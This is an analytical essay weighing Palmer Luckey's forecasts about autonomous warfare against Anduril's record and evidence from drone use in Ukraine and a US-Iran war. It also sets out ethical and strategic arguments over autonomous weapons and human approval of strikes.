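# Palmer Luckey's predictions of autonomous warfare and what Anduril has delivered

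## What Luckey predicted, and why others doubt it

Palmer Luckey is an American inventor and the best-known founder of Anduril Industries, a California company that makes drones, uncrewed submarines, surveillance towers and the software that links them. As a teenager he built the Oculus virtual-reality headset, and in 2014, aged 21, he sold the company behind it to Facebook for $2 billion. Facebook dismissed him in 2017, according to *Oculus founder Palmer Luckey is back, revolutionizing warfare* (Mathews, 2024). He started Anduril that same year. His co-founders included Brian Schimpf, the chief executive, who had worked at the software firm Palantir, and Trae Stephens, a partner at the venture fund Founders Fund. Fortune (2017) reported that a fund run by the investor Peter Thiel planned to support the company.

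Established American arms makers typically win a government contract first, and the government then pays their development costs plus a margin. Anduril instead promised to develop technology first and sell it afterwards, according to Semafor. Luckey argues that working quickly or cheaply loses money for a firm on a cost-plus contract but makes money for one selling a finished product. Anduril's first big project was a virtual wall on the Mexican border. Quartz's *Oculus founder Palmer Luckey is building a defense contractor with consumer technology* reported ten interceptions in the first twelve days of a trial in California, and 55 arrests during a ten-week test in Texas. By May 2026 Anduril had about 7,000 employees, and Luckey's interviewer at the Hoover Institution (2026), a research institute at Stanford, put the company's expected revenue for the year at $4.3 billion.

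Luckey has also become one of the most prominent advocates of weapons that run on AI. His public statements mix forecasts about how armies will fight, advice about what the United States should do, and promises about what Anduril will build. He could be right about one and wrong about another. Autonomous machines might well dominate war even if Anduril's fail, and a correct forecast does not by itself make the advice good.

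### Degrees of autonomy

Much of the dispute turns on the word "autonomous", so take one drone and one enemy truck.

Under remote control, a pilot watches the drone's camera feed and steers it into a truck over a radio or cable link, so the attack fails if the link does. With terminal guidance, the pilot still finds and marks the truck, but software keeps the drone on target for the last stretch of flight, even if jamming (drowning out the radio signal) breaks the link. A semi-autonomous drone flies itself to the area and may pick out vehicles along the way, but it attacks only the truck that a person has selected. An autonomous drone is ordered before launch to search an area for military trucks and hit what it finds. It then picks a truck and attacks without anyone approving that particular attack.

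The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Only the drone with those standing orders fits this definition. The other arrangements keep a human in the loop, meaning a person must approve each attack.

A kill switch and an accountable officer are weaker safeguards than human approval of each strike, though they are often treated as equivalent. Luckey told CBS News in *Tech billionaire Palmer Luckey wants to remake the U.S. military* that all of Anduril's weapons have a "kill switch" that lets an operator step in. The switch helps only while someone is watching and the communications link is working. And an officer who launches a hundred autonomous drones may be held responsible for every strike without having approved any of them.

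### What he has said, and when

- June 2017. Announcing the company, Luckey complained that the pace of innovation in defence had been "slowing for decades" while spending rose. GamesIndustry.biz's *Palmer Luckey launching defense startup* (2017) described a plan to watch borders with laser sensors from self-driving cars. His launch statement did not mention autonomous weapons. The pitch to investors, as he has quoted it since, was that Anduril would save taxpayers hundreds of billions of dollars a year by making tens of billions.
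- August 2018. Luckey and Stephens (2018), in *Silicon Valley Should Stop Ostracizing the Military*, a Washington Post op-ed, agreed with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin that the country leading in AI would gain enormous influence and set the rules for the technology. They differed only on which country it should be. For technology firms this would often "mean picking sides", Luckey wrote in *I published an OpEd on national security in the Washington Post*, a notice on his own website.
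- Late 2018. Here come autonomous weapons, and a forecast with a date. In an interview with Defense & Aerospace Report, *Anduril’s Luckey on His New Company, Defense Innovation* (2018), Luckey said that in 20 or 30 years soldiers would no longer carry their main weapon. Autonomous vehicles would carry the arms, and the soldiers would point out targets. He also predicted that AI would make weapons harder to jam. An operator could tell one of Anduril's helicopter drones to go somewhere and "find all of the white cars", and it would carry on with the job after losing its link.
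- July 2022. The big defence companies were building the wrong things and the big technology companies had "opted out of the defense business", he told Fortune (2022).
- August 2022. In a talk in Sydney he foresaw "much larger numbers of systems" in future conflicts, perhaps "billions of robots", far too many for each to have a pilot. He also said that Anduril would always have a "human in the loop". Julia Scott-Stevenson, a research fellow at the University of Technology Sydney, thought the promise at odds with the vision.
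- July 2024. Speaking to NPR for Michigan Public's *He created Oculus headsets as a teenager*, Luckey said that Anduril's drones for Ukraine had a "brain" able to "look for targets, identify targets and fly into those targets". This was a claim about a product, in the present tense.
- Autumn 2024. At Pepperdine University he attacked the idea that a robot should never decide who lives and who dies. Where, he asked in Gizmodo's account, was the moral high ground in a landmine that cannot tell a school bus from a Russian tank? Slashdot's *Anduril Founder Luckey* summed this up as an endorsement of fully autonomous weapons. The phrase is Slashdot's, but it is a fair reading.
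- April 2025. Luckey (2025), in *The AI Arsenal That Could Stop World War III*, a TED talk, imagined a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in which the United States runs out of precision munitions in eight days. He then replayed the invasion with autonomous drones, submarines and jets, and no Chinese soldier got ashore. A month later he spoke to CBS News of one person commanding 100 aircraft.
- October 2025. On Joe Rogan's podcast he described an internal policy named China27. Anduril works on the assumption that "sometime in 2027, China is going to move on Taiwan", as Defence Connect's *Insight* quoted him. He conceded that he could be wrong: "It might be never", in the excerpt that Briefly's *Palmer Luckey says Anduril has an internal 'China 27' strategy* printed. That same month he told a marketing conference that vehicles able to travel through the earth's crust would define at least the second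 half of the century, a forecast that Novak (2025), in *Palmer Luckey Wants to Take War Underground*, treated with some amusement.
- May 2026. The US Navy needs a thousand ships or more, he told the Hoover Institution, against roughly 300 today. Autonomy could start making useful contributions in about five years and do "the really interesting things" in about ten. Crewless ships would exist, but ships with very small crews would be "much more common", such as an aircraft carrier with 120 people aboard instead of 5,000. This is a good deal tamer than billions of robots.
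- October 2026. Industry should design missiles for car factories and aircraft for tractor factories, he argued in an interview that Terrill (2026), in *Anduril’s Palmer Luckey envisions missiles made in car factories, underground battles*, reported. Days after the interview, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced Project Meridian, a Pentagon study of future weapons that Luckey co-leads.

Luckey's position on human approval changed less than this sequence suggests. In 2018 he already said that a person need not make every decision, so long as a human was "always responsible". In Sydney he used the phrase "human in the loop", but he explained it as a person being "directly responsible" for a life-or-death decision, which need not mean approving each attack. At TED he argued against any general rule that a robot must never pull the trigger, and asked instead whether people were taking responsibility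 for each use of force. He kept insisting on human responsibility, but he replaced a reassurance that listeners could easily mistake for human approval of every attack with an open defence of autonomous weapons. His co-founders sounded more cautious. Stephens had said that "human judgment is incredibly important" and that the company did not want to remove it, according to a report carried by Common Dreams (2024). Schimpf told NPR that AI weapons were "not about taking humans out of the loop".

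### What would count as a hit or a miss

Several of these claims have no date, so they can never be proven wrong. The tests below are stricter than anything Luckey committed to.

| Claim | Kind and due date | Hit | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers stop carrying their main weapon | Forecast, 2038–2048 | Infantry in a large army routinely leave the shooting to autonomous vehicles | The rifle is still standard in 2048 |
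| Wars involve too many machines for a pilot each | Forecast, undated | One person routinely directs many armed machines in combat | Drone numbers grow, and pilot numbers grow with them |
| AI makes weapons harder to jam | Forecast, undated | Drones with AI on board hit targets where jamming stops piloted ones | Armies get round jamming mainly by other means, such as cables |
| China moves on Taiwan | Forecast and planning date, 2027 | China invades or blockades the island by the end of 2027 | It does neither |
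| Ships with tiny crews become common, more so than crewless ones | Forecast, about 2036 | The US Navy runs large warships with a fraction of today's crews | Crews stay near their present size, or crewless ships predominate |
| Underground vehicles define war | Forecast, 2050–2100 | A major power relies on them | Nobody fields them |
| The US should build autonomous weapons in bulk, with Silicon Valley's help | Advice | Washington buys them in quantity and they deter or win wars | Washington buys them and they fail, or does as well without them |
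| Anduril's drones find and strike targets unaided | Promise, from 2024 | Independent evidence of such strikes in combat | Units get the drones but fly them by remote control, or the drones fail |
| Anduril saves taxpayers hundreds of billions a year | Promise, undated | Budgets show savings on that scale | Anduril grows and the savings do not appear |

Advice is neither true nor false, so we judge it by whether the government followed it and whether the results were good. We judge promises about products by three separate achievements. The company delivers the weapon to its customer, the customer fields it by issuing it to units, and those units use it in combat. A contract ceiling, the most that a government may spend under a contract, counts for less than any of these.

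Fox News traces the 2027 window for a Chinese move on Taiwan to a 2021 warning from the top US commander in the Indo-Pacific, so the date was not Luckey's own. In August 2023, Semafor's *The startup with a plan to defend Taiwan* had already linked Anduril's sales pitch to 2027. In March 2026 US intelligence agencies assessed that Chinese leaders did not currently plan to invade in 2027, as Army Times' *US assesses China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027* (2026) reported. Chinese officials see a high risk of failure, according to the passage quoted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Intelligence* (2026). With a year to run, the date looks likely to prove wrong. But a planning date is a weaker claim than a prediction, because a company can sensibly prepare for a war it thinks improbable. Luckey did go further and call a Chinese move "very likely", though he did not tie that judgement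 firmly to 2027. If China makes no move in 2027, the date will have been wrong, but his wider expectation will be only somewhat weakened.

### What others expected in 2017

Many people in 2017 shared Luckey's belief that AI would transform war, and it was as common among those who dreaded the change as among those who welcomed it. Thousands of Google employees, for example, protested against their company's part in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme begun that year to apply AI to drone footage. They feared it could lead to autonomous weapons, and Google pulled out in 2018 (Fortune, 2026).

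Opponents of autonomous weapons had made bolder forecasts than Luckey's horizon of 20 or 30 years for the infantryman's rifle. In an open letter of July 2015, AI and robotics researchers said autonomous weapons would be feasible within years rather than decades. In August 2017, the founders of more than a hundred robotics and AI companies warned the United Nations that such weapons could become a third revolution in warfare.

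*The divide between Silicon Valley and Washington is a national-security threat*, from CISAC, a security-studies centre at Stanford, gave a warning similar to Luckey's about the gulf between technologists and policymakers. Luckey differed in founding a company on that advice while Google was withdrawing from military work.

Luckey's forecast about jamming stands out because it was specific enough to be proved wrong and came more than three years before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In 2018, an interviewer asked him how a force of connected machines could work when Russia and China were investing heavily in ways to block radio signals. Luckey answered that AI would reduce the dependence on those signals.

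### Luckey's case

Luckey bases his case for autonomous weapons on industrial capacity. At TED, he said that China can build ships 232 times as fast as the United States (by October 2025 the figure had become 300), and that America cannot match it ship for ship or soldier for soldier. He argues that America therefore needs very large numbers of cheaper weapons that ordinary factories can make, as Ford's once made a B-24 bomber every 63 minutes. There would be too many of these weapons for each to have a pilot, and an enemy could defeat a remotely controlled weapon by breaking its link. In his view, the weapons must therefore find and fight targets by themselves.

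Luckey expects a visible mass of autonomous weapons to prevent wars, because he thinks countries fight only when they disagree about who would win, and such a force would make the winner clear in advance. He adds that autonomous weapons are not new, since the Aegis system on American destroyers can already lock on and fire without an operator, and missiles that home in on enemy radar date from before the Vietnam era. More recently, he has made his argument depend less on the race with China. In SpyCast's *Palmer Luckey on the Next Generation of Intelligence* (2026), he said that the United States should adopt AI quickly even if it knew for certain that China and Russia would fail to.

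The steps of this argument support different conclusions. Jamming is a good reason for terminal guidance, which leaves the choice of target with a person. It is a reason for full autonomy only where the pilot loses contact before finding a target. The argument from numbers supports more autonomy, but only if armies actually have more machines than pilots. Aegis is a precedent for autonomous weapons, but if a ship shooting down missiles counts as autonomous warfare, the forecast came true decades ago and is not very informative. It is more useful to ask how much of the fighting such weapons do.

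### The doubters' case

The most common doubt is that people see drones and assume they are autonomous. Greg Myre, the NPR correspondent who interviewed Luckey in 2024, wrote that a pilot controls most drones remotely and that the revolution promised by AI weapons companies "hasn't happened yet". People working closely with Ukraine's military told Myre off the record that many of the new weapons, from a range of companies, had flaws, were vulnerable to Russian countermeasures and had not performed as advertised. They thought the weapons had a limited effect on the war. These accounts are anonymous and more than two years old, and because they cover a whole industry, they don't establish that Anduril's weapons had these problems. But Schimpf conceded part of the point, citing Ukrainian estimates that a drone lasts about four weeks before it needs to change. Jacquelyn Schneider, who studies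 military technology at the Hoover Institution, concluded that a weapon soon becomes useless if its software is hard to modify.

P.W. Singer, who writes about war and technology, doubts that the new weapons will replace the old ones: "Of course, you need both." He and Luckey disagree less on this point than it seems. Luckey's TED scenario has autonomous aircraft flying alongside crewed ones. In the Hoover interview, he also defended buying more Tomahawk missiles, a design he dates to the 1960s, because ships and crews are already set up for them.

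Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, worried that nobody can tell what will happen when AI fighter planes from opposing sides meet. When his Hoover interviewer read him the passage, Luckey replied that engineers can build flight software that, unlike a chatbot, responds the same way every time. That addresses how a single aircraft behaves, but Kissinger was worried about an encounter between two, and even two perfectly consistent programs can produce a surprise if neither side has seen the other's code.

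A contract also doesn't show that a weapon works. Mathews wrote in 2024 that a headset deal with the Pentagon "may generate as much as $21.9 billion" for Anduril and Microsoft over a decade, but that potential revenue doesn't measure what they have delivered. The Wall Street Journal has since reported failures in tests of Anduril's drones. In a post that Novak quotes, Luckey accused the newspaper of twisting the work of the company's 200 test engineers.

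The last reason for doubt is that Luckey has a commercial interest in what he predicts. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, objects that talk of an arms race makes any restraint on AI companies look unpatriotic. It is criticizing the big AI firms and their demands for government support, but the objection applies at least as well to an arms maker. Luckey more or less concedes this. According to Mathews, he calls his own appearances at conferences and in the media "propagandizing". He told the Hoover audience, "Don't trust me", and recommended that they ask the military units that operate the weapons. When asked whether a Pentagon budget of $1.5 trillion was too large, he replied that he could not say so, "because then I'm liable to get less of it". His commercial interest doesn't make his forecasts false, but it does affect which forecasts the public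 hears, and his tend to describe wars in which the winning side needs what Anduril sells.

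## How autonomous are the wars in Ukraine and Iran?

Drones now cause around 70 to 80 percent of losses in Ukraine. People often quote this figure as if it were the share of attacks in which software, rather than a pilot, finds the target or holds the drone on it. Both shares bear on Luckey's forecast about war, but there is no good figure for the share of attacks that use software this way, which was tiny in 2024 and has clearly grown since.

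### What the counts measure

Drones killed or severely wounded 32,739 Russian soldiers in September 2026, about 70 percent of the total of 46,230, according to Ukrainian figures reported by Rushton (2026) in *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January*. Ukraine's Defence Ministry says that units record every such hit on video in Delta, the army's battlefield software, and that Brave1, a state body supporting defence start-ups, checks the footage. Units exchange points earned from verified hits for more drones and other gear, which gives them a strong reason to film their drone strikes. Drone hits are therefore probably better documented than deaths from shells or mines. The figures also all come from one side in the war.

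Other estimates are similar but less exact. The Kyiv Independent (2026) attributed around 80 percent of all battlefield casualties to small drones. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk et al., 2026), a study for the French institute Ifri, described a rise in that share from under 10 percent in 2022 to 70–80 percent by 2025. It cites an interview with the commander of a Ukrainian drone platoon, so this is an informed estimate, not a count.

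The still higher percentages refer to strikes, which include hits on vehicles and equipment. Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, reported 819,737 successful drone strikes in 2025, all confirmed on video, according to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores* (2026). Around the middle of 2026, he said drones accounted for more than 90 percent of strikes (Glavnoe, *Fedorov*, 2026). By September, after leaving office, he put the figure at 95 percent (Thomas, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*, 2026). *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, gives a lower figure of roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides, but does not explain how it was reached.

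In December 2024, Ukraine attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry. The robots cleared mines and fired machine guns. People operated the machines by remote control, as CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* pointed out in March 2025, but the attack otherwise looked very much like the war Luckey describes.

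According to the same CSIS study, Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with onboard AI in 2024, equal to about half of one percent of the nearly two million drones it built that year. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that AI guidance spread to short-range drones on a large scale in 2025, and in 2026 to the winged drones that attack supply convoys far behind the front.

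The best-documented of these is the Hornet, an American loitering munition (a drone with a warhead that circles until a target is found and then dives on it). Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, and most of those strikes relied on AI guidance and targeting, according to a single unnamed defence source quoted in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026). Fedorov's count of more than 800,000 targets struck by around mid-2026 works out at roughly 400,000 a quarter, so even if every Hornet had hit something, Hornets would account for only about 2.5 percent of strikes. An unknown number of short-range drones also use AI guidance. The true share of AI-guided strikes may therefore be several times higher, but the evidence is far too weak to conclude that software guides most attacks in Ukraine.

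### How jamming creates a demand for autonomy

The typical weapon of the war in Ukraine is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft that a pilot usually steers by radio. The radio link is weakest near the target, where the pilot needs it most. The drone flies low there, so hills and buildings may block the signal, and enemy jammers are close by. Kostiuk and colleagues describe how jammers shrank during 2023 from truck-mounted systems to devices of 1 to 30 kilograms. When the video breaks up in the last few hundred metres, the pilot can no longer steer, and the drone drifts off course or falls.

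Terminal guidance fills this gap. A small computer with its own camera sits beside the drone's ordinary electronics and takes over steering once the pilot has marked a target. Kostiuk and colleagues note that the simplest versions need no trained AI model because they only follow a patch of visual contrast. More advanced ones recognise types of object, which helps them keep tracking a partly hidden vehicle. CSIS found that target-recognition software, which once worked at about 300 metres, now locks on at around a kilometre in combat and at up to two kilometres in good conditions.

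Tracking a target is a different task from choosing one. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War judged in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* that drones with machine vision still needed a person to distinguish targets.

Jamming also disrupts satellite navigation. During Ukraine's 2023 offensive, it cut the accuracy of Excalibur, a satellite-guided artillery shell, from 70 percent to 6 percent. Long-range drones can now get around this by comparing the roads and rivers beneath them with stored satellite images, according to the Ukrainian ministry's account in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026).

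CSIS estimated from interviews with Ukrainian officers and manufacturers that autonomous navigation, including the last approach to the target, raises a drone's success rate from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. If each drone has the same independent chance *p* of hitting, an army needs an average of 1/*p* drones per hit. To be at least 90 percent sure of one or more hits, it must send *n* drones, where *n* is large enough that (1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.1.

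| Chance that one drone hits | Average drones per hit | Drones for a 90% chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 22 |
| 20% | 5 | 11 |
| 70% | 1.4 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.25 | 2 |

These averages fit the study's report that units can often use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. They fit less well with CSIS's headline claim that strikes become "three to four times more likely to succeed". Going from 10 to 70 percent is a sevenfold gain, and only the top of the unaided range gives a gain as low as CSIS claims.

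The figures may be unreliable because some of the people interviewed sell the technology, and a success can mean landing within a "reasonable radius" instead of on a chosen point. The drones' chances of success also aren't really independent. A jammer that stops the first drone will probably stop the next five, so sending more piloted drones may achieve less than the table implies. The direction of the effect is still believable, and Ukrainian officials complain about piloted drones. Max Makarchuk, head of AI at Brave1, told Euromaidan Press that the percentage of drones reaching their targets was constantly falling.

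Terminal guidance reduces the skill needed for a strike as well as the number of drones. Soldiers can learn to use the autonomous features in half an hour to a day, according to CSIS. But terminal guidance has done much less to reduce the number of people needed. A typical mission still takes three to six people for one FPV drone: a pilot, someone watching the sensors, an engineer to prepare the warhead and a commander to approve the attack. Luckey predicted wars with too many machines for each to have its own pilot, but strike teams in Ukraine still usually have more people than drones.

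### The drone on a cable

Fibre-optic drones avoid jamming by a cruder method that needs no AI. The drone unreels a thin glass cable behind it as it flies, and the cable carries the video and commands that would otherwise travel by radio. Jammers can't interrupt this link, and the drone gives off no radio signal that would reveal its position. The pilot can also fly it along a trench or into a building without losing the picture.

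Kostiuk and colleagues report that Ukraine experimented with cable-guided drones from 2022 but struggled to produce them in quantity, while Russia began mass production in November 2024. By April 2026, 32 percent of Ukraine's drones and 24 percent of Russia's used cable guidance, according to StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026), which does not explain where the percentages come from.

The cable makes the drone heavier, slower and harder to handle, and limits its range. Russian versions usually reach 10–25 kilometres, though some reports mention 50 or even 65. The drone also needs a pilot for the whole flight, which matters to an army short of soldiers. A drone operator quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* found autonomy appealing partly because it would let one person direct several strikes at once.

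Luckey's 2018 forecast that AI would make weapons harder to jam has held up well, though he did not mention cables, which solved the problem close to the front at about the same time as AI or a little earlier. Cables are no use deep behind the front, where on-board software has a clear advantage. The Hornet's range is more than 200 kilometres, and nine of 13 strike videos that France 24 examined showed attacks more than 80 kilometres beyond the front, according to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (2026).

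### Swarms, and attacks that nobody approved

Ukraine uses small drone swarms. A person marks the area to attack, and the drones decide among themselves when and how to attack, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by The Decoder. A typical mission involves one reconnaissance drone and two carrying explosives. Swarmer, a Ukrainian firm, trained the software on data from more than 82,000 combat missions, and units usually fly three to eight drones at a time with it. Kostiuk and colleagues call swarming experimental, because larger groups overload the radio network and cost more, and because soldiers at the front remain wary of it. The swarms make some decisions that pilots would otherwise make about how to carry out an attack, but they don't decide what to attack.

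The boldest claim about fully autonomous killing comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, who said at an embassy press event that Ukraine had sent ten quadcopters to the front in 2024, set to attack whatever they found in a given area. New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) broke the story. Piloted drones later flew over the area, and their operators concluded that the losses included "a couple of soldiers, one truck", according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). Tom's Hardware considers this the most compelling evidence so far. Even if it is, the evidence is thin, because it rests on one man in the drone business speaking two years afterwards, and the result was inferred from what other drones saw later. The test is plausible, but it doesn't show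 that such drones are in regular use.

Evidence of this kind will often be poor because, as Small Wars Journal (2026) explains, a drone without a data link may leave no video or operator's log, so outsiders can hardly check what it attacked or who was responsible. A lack of confirmed cases is therefore less reassuring than it sounds.

The Hornet matters more than the ten quadcopters because Ukraine uses it by the thousand. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War told France 24 that its partial AI guidance lets it "independently select its target" once it is over Russian territory. If that is right, the Hornet meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, and such weapons are already in regular use. But a source close to its maker, Perennial Autonomy, told Janes (2026) that the company does not support fully autonomous target selection or engagement. The source was discussing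 the company's smaller Bumblebee drone, whose software proposes targets for a person to choose from. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless the Hornet is an exception or Barros meant something narrower, such as picking one truck from a convoy that an operator has already chosen. A Russian security source quoted by the state agency Tass said most of the Ukrainian drones that strike inside Russia fly pre-programmed routes, but this doesn't settle whether they select their own targets.

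On the Russian side, the V2U drone has the strongest claim to autonomy, but CSIS contradicts itself about how autonomous it is. CSIS writes that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning a drone that plans its route, finds its target and decides how to strike, and that the V2U comes closest. Later in the same paper, it writes that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems". The first statement sets a higher bar than the Pentagon, which counts a weapon as autonomous if it can select and attack a target, even if it didn't plan its own mission. The V2U could therefore be an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definition even if it falls short of end-to-end autonomy.

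Elsewhere, people still make the decision but have less and less to do. In June 2026 Ukraine announced that an interceptor drone had shot down a Shahed, the long-range attack drone that Russia sends against Ukrainian cities, with 95 percent of the engagement automated. Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026) reported that the operator did the rest with a single click. That click counts as human approval, but it would be very easy to remove. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reported that President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027.

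There is much less autonomy on the ground, where Luckey predicts that vehicles will carry the weapons and soldiers will only point out targets. Ukrainian units typically have two or three robots for every 30 soldiers, mostly for moving supplies and evacuating the wounded. Operators usually control them from nearby, by hand or with some automation. Ukraine's military shares Luckey's aim of getting people out of direct combat. His forecast runs to 2038 at the earliest, so the limited autonomy today does not contradict it.

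### Revolution or gradual change?

The former Google chief Eric Schmidt calls the war one of the largest revolutions in military affairs in history, according to The Insider's *General AI* (2026). Schmidt founded Perennial Autonomy and, like Luckey, sells the kind of technology he makes predictions about. Axe, a journalist who does not sell drones, also describes AI guidance as a paradigm shift and thinks the attacks on supply convoys may be decisive.

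The best-known sceptics wrote before AI guidance became common. Stephen Biddle, a political scientist at Columbia University, argued in 2023 that loss rates in Ukraine resembled those of the world wars, and that results still depended mostly on how well armies used cover, dispersal and reserves. In 2024 Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security judged that drones had changed warfare incrementally rather than revolutionising it.

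Part of their argument now looks weaker. A Ukrainian military spokesman said in September 2026 that drones now watch and attack across a zone up to 20 kilometres deep, and that Russia has largely stopped using tanks in assaults. Soldiers move in groups of two or three. This is a revolution if the word means that armies can no longer fight as they did in 2022.

Biddle's point about how armies fight has held up better. In *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine*, published by the Royal United Services Institute in London, an analyst gives improved drones some credit for Ukraine's better position, but "much more" to the way Ukraine now combines them with infantry and artillery. Kostiuk and colleagues likewise treat small drones as a natural development of land warfare between two sides that are weak in the air, and warn against seeing them as a replacement for air power. An army with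 a strong air force might fight quite differently.

Most of the change the two camps are debating came from cheap drones flown by human pilots. Drones were already causing most casualties by 2025, when AI guidance was only starting to spread. The evidence for a revolution in autonomy comes almost entirely from the past year and a half, and largely from the campaign against Russian supply lines.

### Iran, and who made the drones

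The United States had a strong air force in its 2026 war with Iran, and the drones it used were mostly not very autonomous. It reportedly lost 24 MQ-9 Reapers. Crews fly these large drones remotely over a satellite link, so the losses show that slow aircraft are vulnerable to air defences and reveal little about AI. American forces also used LUCAS, a cheap attack drone modelled on Iran's Shahed. In its basic role it flies to coordinates that people chose beforehand, which makes it more like a slow cruise missile than a machine that searches for targets. Of the three systems, Merops relies most on software. A crew launches this interceptor at an incoming drone, and it can steer itself through the final approach. The United States reportedly bought 13,000 of them.

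The war also gave a reason to want uncrewed aircraft, whether autonomous or remotely piloted, because they have no crew to rescue if they are shot down. When Iran shot down an American F-15E on 2 April, the rescue of its two crew members took 155 aircraft and hundreds of people, according to CSIS.

Ukraine says it makes about 96 percent of its drones at home, though Kostiuk and colleagues note that its factories depend on Chinese chips, magnets, motors and batteries. Perennial Autonomy, which makes the Hornet and Merops, stands out among American suppliers, and Ukraine's drone forces were sent tens of thousands of its Bumblebees. Anduril made none of the systems behind the figures above, though its Ghost and Altius drones also went to Ukraine and its counter-drone equipment is in use in the United States.

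## Must the United States build autonomous weapons, and has it?

Most of the drones the United States used in its war with Iran had little autonomy. Luckey thinks the country needs autonomous weapons in very large numbers. He argues that America's rivals will build them whatever America does, that large numbers of cheap machines deter attack, and that a weapon able to tell targets apart is morally better than a landmine, which cannot. Someone could accept any one of these claims and still disagree that the country needs so many autonomous weapons.

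### Rivals will build them anyway

Luckey is probably right about this. Russia's V2U drone may already meet the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, and China has strong reasons to want such weapons. At the Hoover Institution, Luckey added that he would rather have China's military problem than America's, because China is "building one military with one purpose", the capture of Taiwan, while the United States must prepare to fight on two or more fronts anywhere in the world.

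Critics reply that every country can reason this way, and that all may end up less safe. In a 2017 article on strategic stability, the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer argued that autonomous weapons would encourage an arms race and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. Two opposing systems might also trigger each other before anyone could intervene. Human Rights Watch, which has called for a ban since 2012, wants a treaty against weapons that operate without meaningful human control.

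Compliance with a treaty against autonomous weapons would be hard to check, because a drone that waits for an operator's click and one that doesn't may be the same drone with different software. Campaigners point to the treaty against anti-personnel mines, which more than 160 countries joined. But five members that border Russia have since decided to leave it, which suggests that bans hold least well among countries that expect to be invaded.

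Even if rivals violated a ban on autonomous weapons, the United States wouldn't have to build them too. It could respond to autonomous drones with interceptors and jammers, or with drones whose targets people still choose. Luckey's argument also depends on weapons that wait for human approval losing to those that don't. That is most plausible when communications fail or when too many missiles arrive at once for people to handle. It is much less clear for an ordinary strike on a truck, and the war in Ukraine hasn't settled the question, because people there still appear to choose most of the targets.

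### Would cheap machines prevent a war?

Luckey's case for deterrence depends partly on the cost of maintaining forces in peacetime. He told the Hoover Institution that a crewed navy can cost almost as much then as at war, because crews must keep sailing to stay ready. He said ships with little or no crew could sit in a wrapper filled with argon gas until a war came. He calls this the "Twinkie ship", after the snack cake, and says it would last a thousand years.

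This is hard to reconcile with what his own chief executive has said about how quickly drones in Ukraine go out of date. A hull may last for decades in storage, but software written to beat last year's jammers may fail against newer ones. Engineers could update stored ships, but they would learn less about faults if the ships never sailed. An enemy can count stored ships by satellite but can't see whether their software works, so the ships may deter it less than one would expect from their number.

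Human Rights Watch worries instead that leaders will start wars more readily if they risk machines rather than soldiers. Attackers can use cheap machines too. Taiwan, however, is a favourable case for Luckey's argument. To occupy the island, an army must carry its soldiers across at least 130 kilometres of open water in ships that are hard to hide, while the defender only has to sink enough of them. Large numbers of cheap anti-ship weapons would probably help the defender more than the attacker.

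That is a good argument for buying such weapons for Taiwan, and for Luckey's wish that the United States become the "world gun store", arming allies instead of fighting for them. It is a weaker argument for autonomy. Russia invaded Ukraine before either army had drones in today's numbers, so the war provides little evidence about whether drones deter an invasion. It does show that drones can inflict extremely heavy losses on an advancing army, but pilots flew most of the drones that did this.

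### Better than a landmine

Luckey's comparison of autonomous weapons to landmines sets a low standard. Most countries have renounced anti-personnel mines because they can't distinguish a soldier from a child. The realistic alternative to an autonomous drone is usually the same drone with a person approving the attack, which Luckey's comparison omits.

Luckey's best example is a destroyer. He told the Hoover Institution that software examining its heat, outline, radio emissions and wake could not mistake it for a fishing boat, and that he would bet his life on it. He may well be right about destroyers, but Human Rights Watch is more concerned with a soldier trying to surrender or a civilian carrying a rifle, where the lawfulness of an attack depends on the person's intent.

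Even a very accurate weapon can direct a large share of its attacks at civilians in a place where few vehicles are military. Suppose a drone recognises and attacks a fraction *d* of the military vehicles it sees and wrongly attacks a fraction *f* of the civilian ones. If a fraction *m* of all the vehicles are military, the share of its attacks that fall on civilians is *f*(1 − *m*) / [*f*(1 − *m*) + *dm*]. The figures below are invented, with *d* at 95 percent and *f* at 1 percent.

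| Military share of traffic | Military vehicles attacked, per 1,000 seen | Civilian vehicles attacked | Share of attacks on civilians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 5 | 1% |
| 5% | 47.5 | 9.5 | 17% |
| 1% | 9.5 | 9.9 | 51% |

A commander has to judge the place and time as well as the weapon, because software that is tolerable on a road full of tanks is appalling among commuters.

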